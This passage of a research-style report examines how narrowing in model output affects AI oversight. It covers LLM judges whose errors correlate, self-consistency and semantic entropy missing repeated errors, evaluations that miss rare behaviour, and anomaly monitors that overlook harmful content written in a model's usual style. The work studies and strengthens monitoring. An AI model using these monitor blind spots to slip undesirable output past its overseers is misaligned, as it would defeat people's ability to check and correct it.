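In Turgeman and Tirer's model, progress slows when the generated share reaches half. A 35% share of new pages would be below that threshold, and Graphite's estimate would be close to it. But the share of pages can differ from the share of training text, because developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and some generated pages may be very long or very short. The threshold also assumes a faithful generator.

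### AI assistance and human writing

Many pages are partly human and partly generated, because people ask a model to polish what they wrote. Sourati and colleagues studied this kind of writing in an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts.

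Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. In 87% of cases, the rewritten text's similarity in meaning to the original was above 0.95. Rewriting also lowered the accuracy of computer models at inferring the writers' personal characteristics by an average of six percentage points. Some links between language and personality weakened, such as the one between pronouns and extraversion, but others survived, such as the one between negative emotion words and neuroticism.

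As in the essay comparison, style narrows much more than meaning. The similarity scores may overstate how much meaning survives. A text and its rewrite share a subject and usually most of their content words, so a rewrite that loses a subtle point could still score highly. The models in the study are also old, and people don't always accept a suggested rewrite in full.

Human writing polished by a model is better training data than fully generated text in one respect, because its ideas come from many different people. Removing every page that a detector flags could therefore discard human ideas along with the uniform style.

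Generated style may also spread to text that people write without help. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion article, argues that people absorb the models' habits of expression, which then enter the data for future models. The rewriting experiment does not test this, because it measures how models change a text, not how people write afterwards. If people do absorb these habits, removing generated pages would not fully protect future training data, because some of the narrowing would be in text that people wrote themselves.

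## Consequences for oversight and monitoring

Developers use model output to check models because people can't read everything models write. Two common checks are grading one model with another and sampling one model many times. Both are less informative when output is narrow, and several studies have measured these problems. Narrow output could also make unusual output easier to notice, but so far this is supported by argument rather than measurement.

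### Models that judge other models

A language model used as a judge reads another model's answer and scores it. This helps only if the judge tends to be right where the other model is wrong. If both have learned the same misconception, the judge will score the mistake as correct. Different vendors' models write similar answers to open-ended prompts, but this doesn't show that they make the same mistakes, so researchers have measured shared errors directly.

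*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader. But more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

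Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity starts from how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and corrects for $c_{\text{exp}}$, the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

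Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

Nine judge models marked free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Their scores correlated with the similarity between judge and model, at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

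Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, and that the trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. Post-training may contribute to this, but they didn't isolate its effect, and they caution that none of their results establish causes.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Using several judges helps less when their errors correlate. Suppose the error of each of $n$ judges has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

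$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

Independent judges would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Five judges with an error correlation of 0.6 count as $5/3.4$, or about 1.5. However many judges join the panel, the number never exceeds $1/0.6$, or about 1.7.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge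 scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the majority vote. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Many of these items were ambiguous, so some apparent errors may be reasonable minority views. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7. Panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 on the three datasets. These human figures are approximate because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing labels at random from the pooled human answers.

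The gap between models and people may be wider in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research, which may not have used comparable questions.

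Unanimous agreement is also less reassuring than it seems. For independent advisers who are each right with probability $p$ on a yes-or-no question, a unanimous answer from $K$ of them is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^K}$$

If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 98.6% of the time when they all agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that users can't tell a unanimously right panel from a unanimously wrong one, and that correlated errors can make unanimous errors more common. In Kohli's main experiment, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

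Sasahara and colleagues also show that good independent advisers often disagree. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost always right. A panel whose members rarely disagree may therefore have correlated errors, unless the questions are easy.

### Choosing different judges

Developers might try to solve this by taking the judge from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models on sets of true and false claims. If two models accept false claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept the same false claim with probability

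$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Together, they would both accept about 10% of the same false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to about 8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to about 7%.

These two correlations are the averages Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its hidden states. In the real data, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A more accurate judge from the same family could therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

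Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language model judges repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors. The data can't show whether shared training caused this, because unclear marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters could also have contributed.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some of the errors two models share without using the correct answers. It gives both models a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. On the models' written answers, it caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency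 to answer yes. The check would find fewer errors in models that contradict themselves less often.

### When agreement between models works

On some tasks, agreement between models can still be good evidence that an answer is right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve problems separately, then took the most common answer. That answer was right on 70.0% of 30 competition maths problems, compared with 43.3% for the most common of 32 answers from one model. On a larger set of maths problems, answers that all four models agreed on were right 99.5% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time, partly because the models shared conventions such as a default unit.

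Errors in this experiment had a correlation of 0.47 between different families, higher than in Kohli's panel. Voting still worked because this correlation measures only whether models fail on the same problem, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Two models that fail on a maths problem can give different numbers, which splits the wrong votes. Judges that can only accept or reject a solution give the same verdict whenever they are wrong about it. Models that solve the problem themselves may therefore be a better check than models that mark someone else's solution, at least when many wrong answers are possible.

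The results are less encouraging where no program can check the answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

### Judges where people disagree

When a question has no single right answer, the concern is whether a judge reflects the range of human opinion. For the Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended queries, and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judges. The models' scores tracked the human ones less well when people disagreed about the answers or when the answers were of similar quality.

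Jiang and colleagues worry that a reward model may give different scores to answers that people like equally. The odds formula for preference training shows that even a small difference in reward can nearly eliminate one of the answers. A poorly calibrated reward model can therefore both narrow a language model's output and fail to detect the narrowing.

Part of the drop would occur with any judge, however, because answers that differ little in quality are harder to rank. Suppose a judge's score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error with variance 1. The score's correlation with quality is 0.71 if quality also has variance 1, but falls to 0.45 if quality has variance 0.25. To find out how much of the drop is specific to models, researchers could measure how well one group of human raters predicts another group's average rating of the same answers.

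### Why repeated answers are weak evidence

Other checks sample one model several times and use agreement among the answers as a sign that the answer is right. Self-consistency takes the most common answer. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy from each group's share of the answers, so it is zero when every answer means the same thing.

Agreement among a model's samples is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the model often repeats its wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and ten samples all agree for 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Agreement then raises the probability that the answer is right from 60% to 93%. If training makes the model more repetitive, and the samples now agree for 98% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, agreement raises the probability only to 68%.

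*The Alignment Tax* measured how often this kind of agreement occurs on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In its main test, which grouped answers by overlapping words, all ten samples from an aligned model fell into one group for 40% of the questions. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 28.5% of questions after post-training and on 1.0% before it. Grouping answers by embeddings instead raised the 40% to 79%. The rate also depends on the training recipe, and was only 0.5% for Tülu 3.

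When all the sampled answers to a question fall into a single group by meaning, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't distinguish the two. Token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about individual tokens, was still higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples and in its greedy answer. Semantic entropy ranked these errors as more uncertain than correct answers only 36% to 54% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples. This is largely because of how they selected the errors, since a set of identical answers has the lowest possible entropy. Their more important finding is that as model size increased, varied errors became much rarer, while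 repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that resampling can't reveal.

A second model can help detect errors that a model repeats. The larger Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Adding another model's hidden states to a classifier improved its detection of repeated errors in every test. The low overlap is compatible with the high agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong and offered few wrong answers to choose from.

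TruthfulQA is a hard case for these checks because it targets falsehoods that models produce with high confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA with a score of only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and concluded that semantic entropy detects uncertainty rather than incorrectness. Repeated sampling can still catch errors when a model's answers vary from sample to sample.

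### Behaviour that samples miss

Behavioural evaluations run a model on test prompts and count how often it does something undesirable. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.001 per answer, the chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 samples. A service that handles a million similar requests would meanwhile expect about 1,000 instances.

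Narrow output makes the problem worse when an evaluation draws many samples from few prompts. Suppose two answers to the same prompt almost always agree on whether the behaviour occurs, with a correlation of 0.9. By the formula for judges, 50 answers to one prompt are then equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, so an evaluation with 1,000 answers spread evenly over 20 prompts is equivalent to about 22. One answer to each of 1,000 different prompts would be more informative. However, the repetition means that a few samples are enough to establish a model's usual answer to a prompt.

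More samples don't help if the behaviour almost never occurs under the prompts being tested. Dierking and colleagues point out that neutral prompts show only a model's default perspective, not whether it would take another on request. Removing the chat template or asking for a list can also change which answers appear. These experiments studied opinions and writing, but an evaluation that uses only default prompts could miss dangerous behaviour for the same reason. Testers can reduce the risk by varying the wording, format and instructions.

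### Narrow output as a baseline for monitoring

A monitor can also compare each new output with a model's normal output and flag the ones that differ most. This should work better for a predictable model, because a departure of a given size should stand out more when ordinary outputs lie close together. Dierking and colleagues note that post-training is meant to narrow behaviour, so that desirable behaviour becomes reliable and undesirable behaviour rare.

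Suppose a monitor gives each output a single score. The scores are normally distributed around 0 for ordinary outputs and around 2 for undesirable ones, with the same spread. The table shows how many undesirable outputs the monitor catches at two false alarm rates.

| Ordinary outputs wrongly flagged | Undesirable outputs caught, standard deviation 1 | Undesirable outputs caught, standard deviation 0.5 |
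|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 61% |

The low rate of false alarms matters because undesirable outputs are rare. If ten outputs in a million are undesirable, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

This is only a calculation, and it favours the monitor by assuming that post-training leaves undesirable outputs as far from the centre as before. Training might instead pull them inward along with everything else. The diversity studies described so far measured how narrow the output was, but did not test whether that narrowness helped anyone detect departures from it.

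A monitor that compares output with a model's usual output detects what is unusual, which may not be what is harmful. If the model's usual answer is wrong, the error is part of the baseline, so the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied would look normal. The monitor could also flag a good answer because the user asked for an unusual style or point of view. To avoid this, it would need a separate baseline for each kind of request, and these baselines would be less precise for rare requests.

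It also matters whether a monitor compares style or meaning. Machine-written essays were much more uniform than human ones in style but about as varied in meaning when researchers pooled many topics. A monitor that relies mainly on style could therefore miss a harmful statement written in a model's usual manner. Embeddings meant to capture meaning don't reliably solve this, because answers with different ideas can still have similar embeddings.

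Researchers could test whether narrow output helps monitoring by comparing successive training stages of one model. At each stage, they would generate examples of the same undesirable behaviour and mix them into the model's ordinary output. If narrow output helps, a monitor should catch more of these examples at the later stages for the same rate of false alarms.
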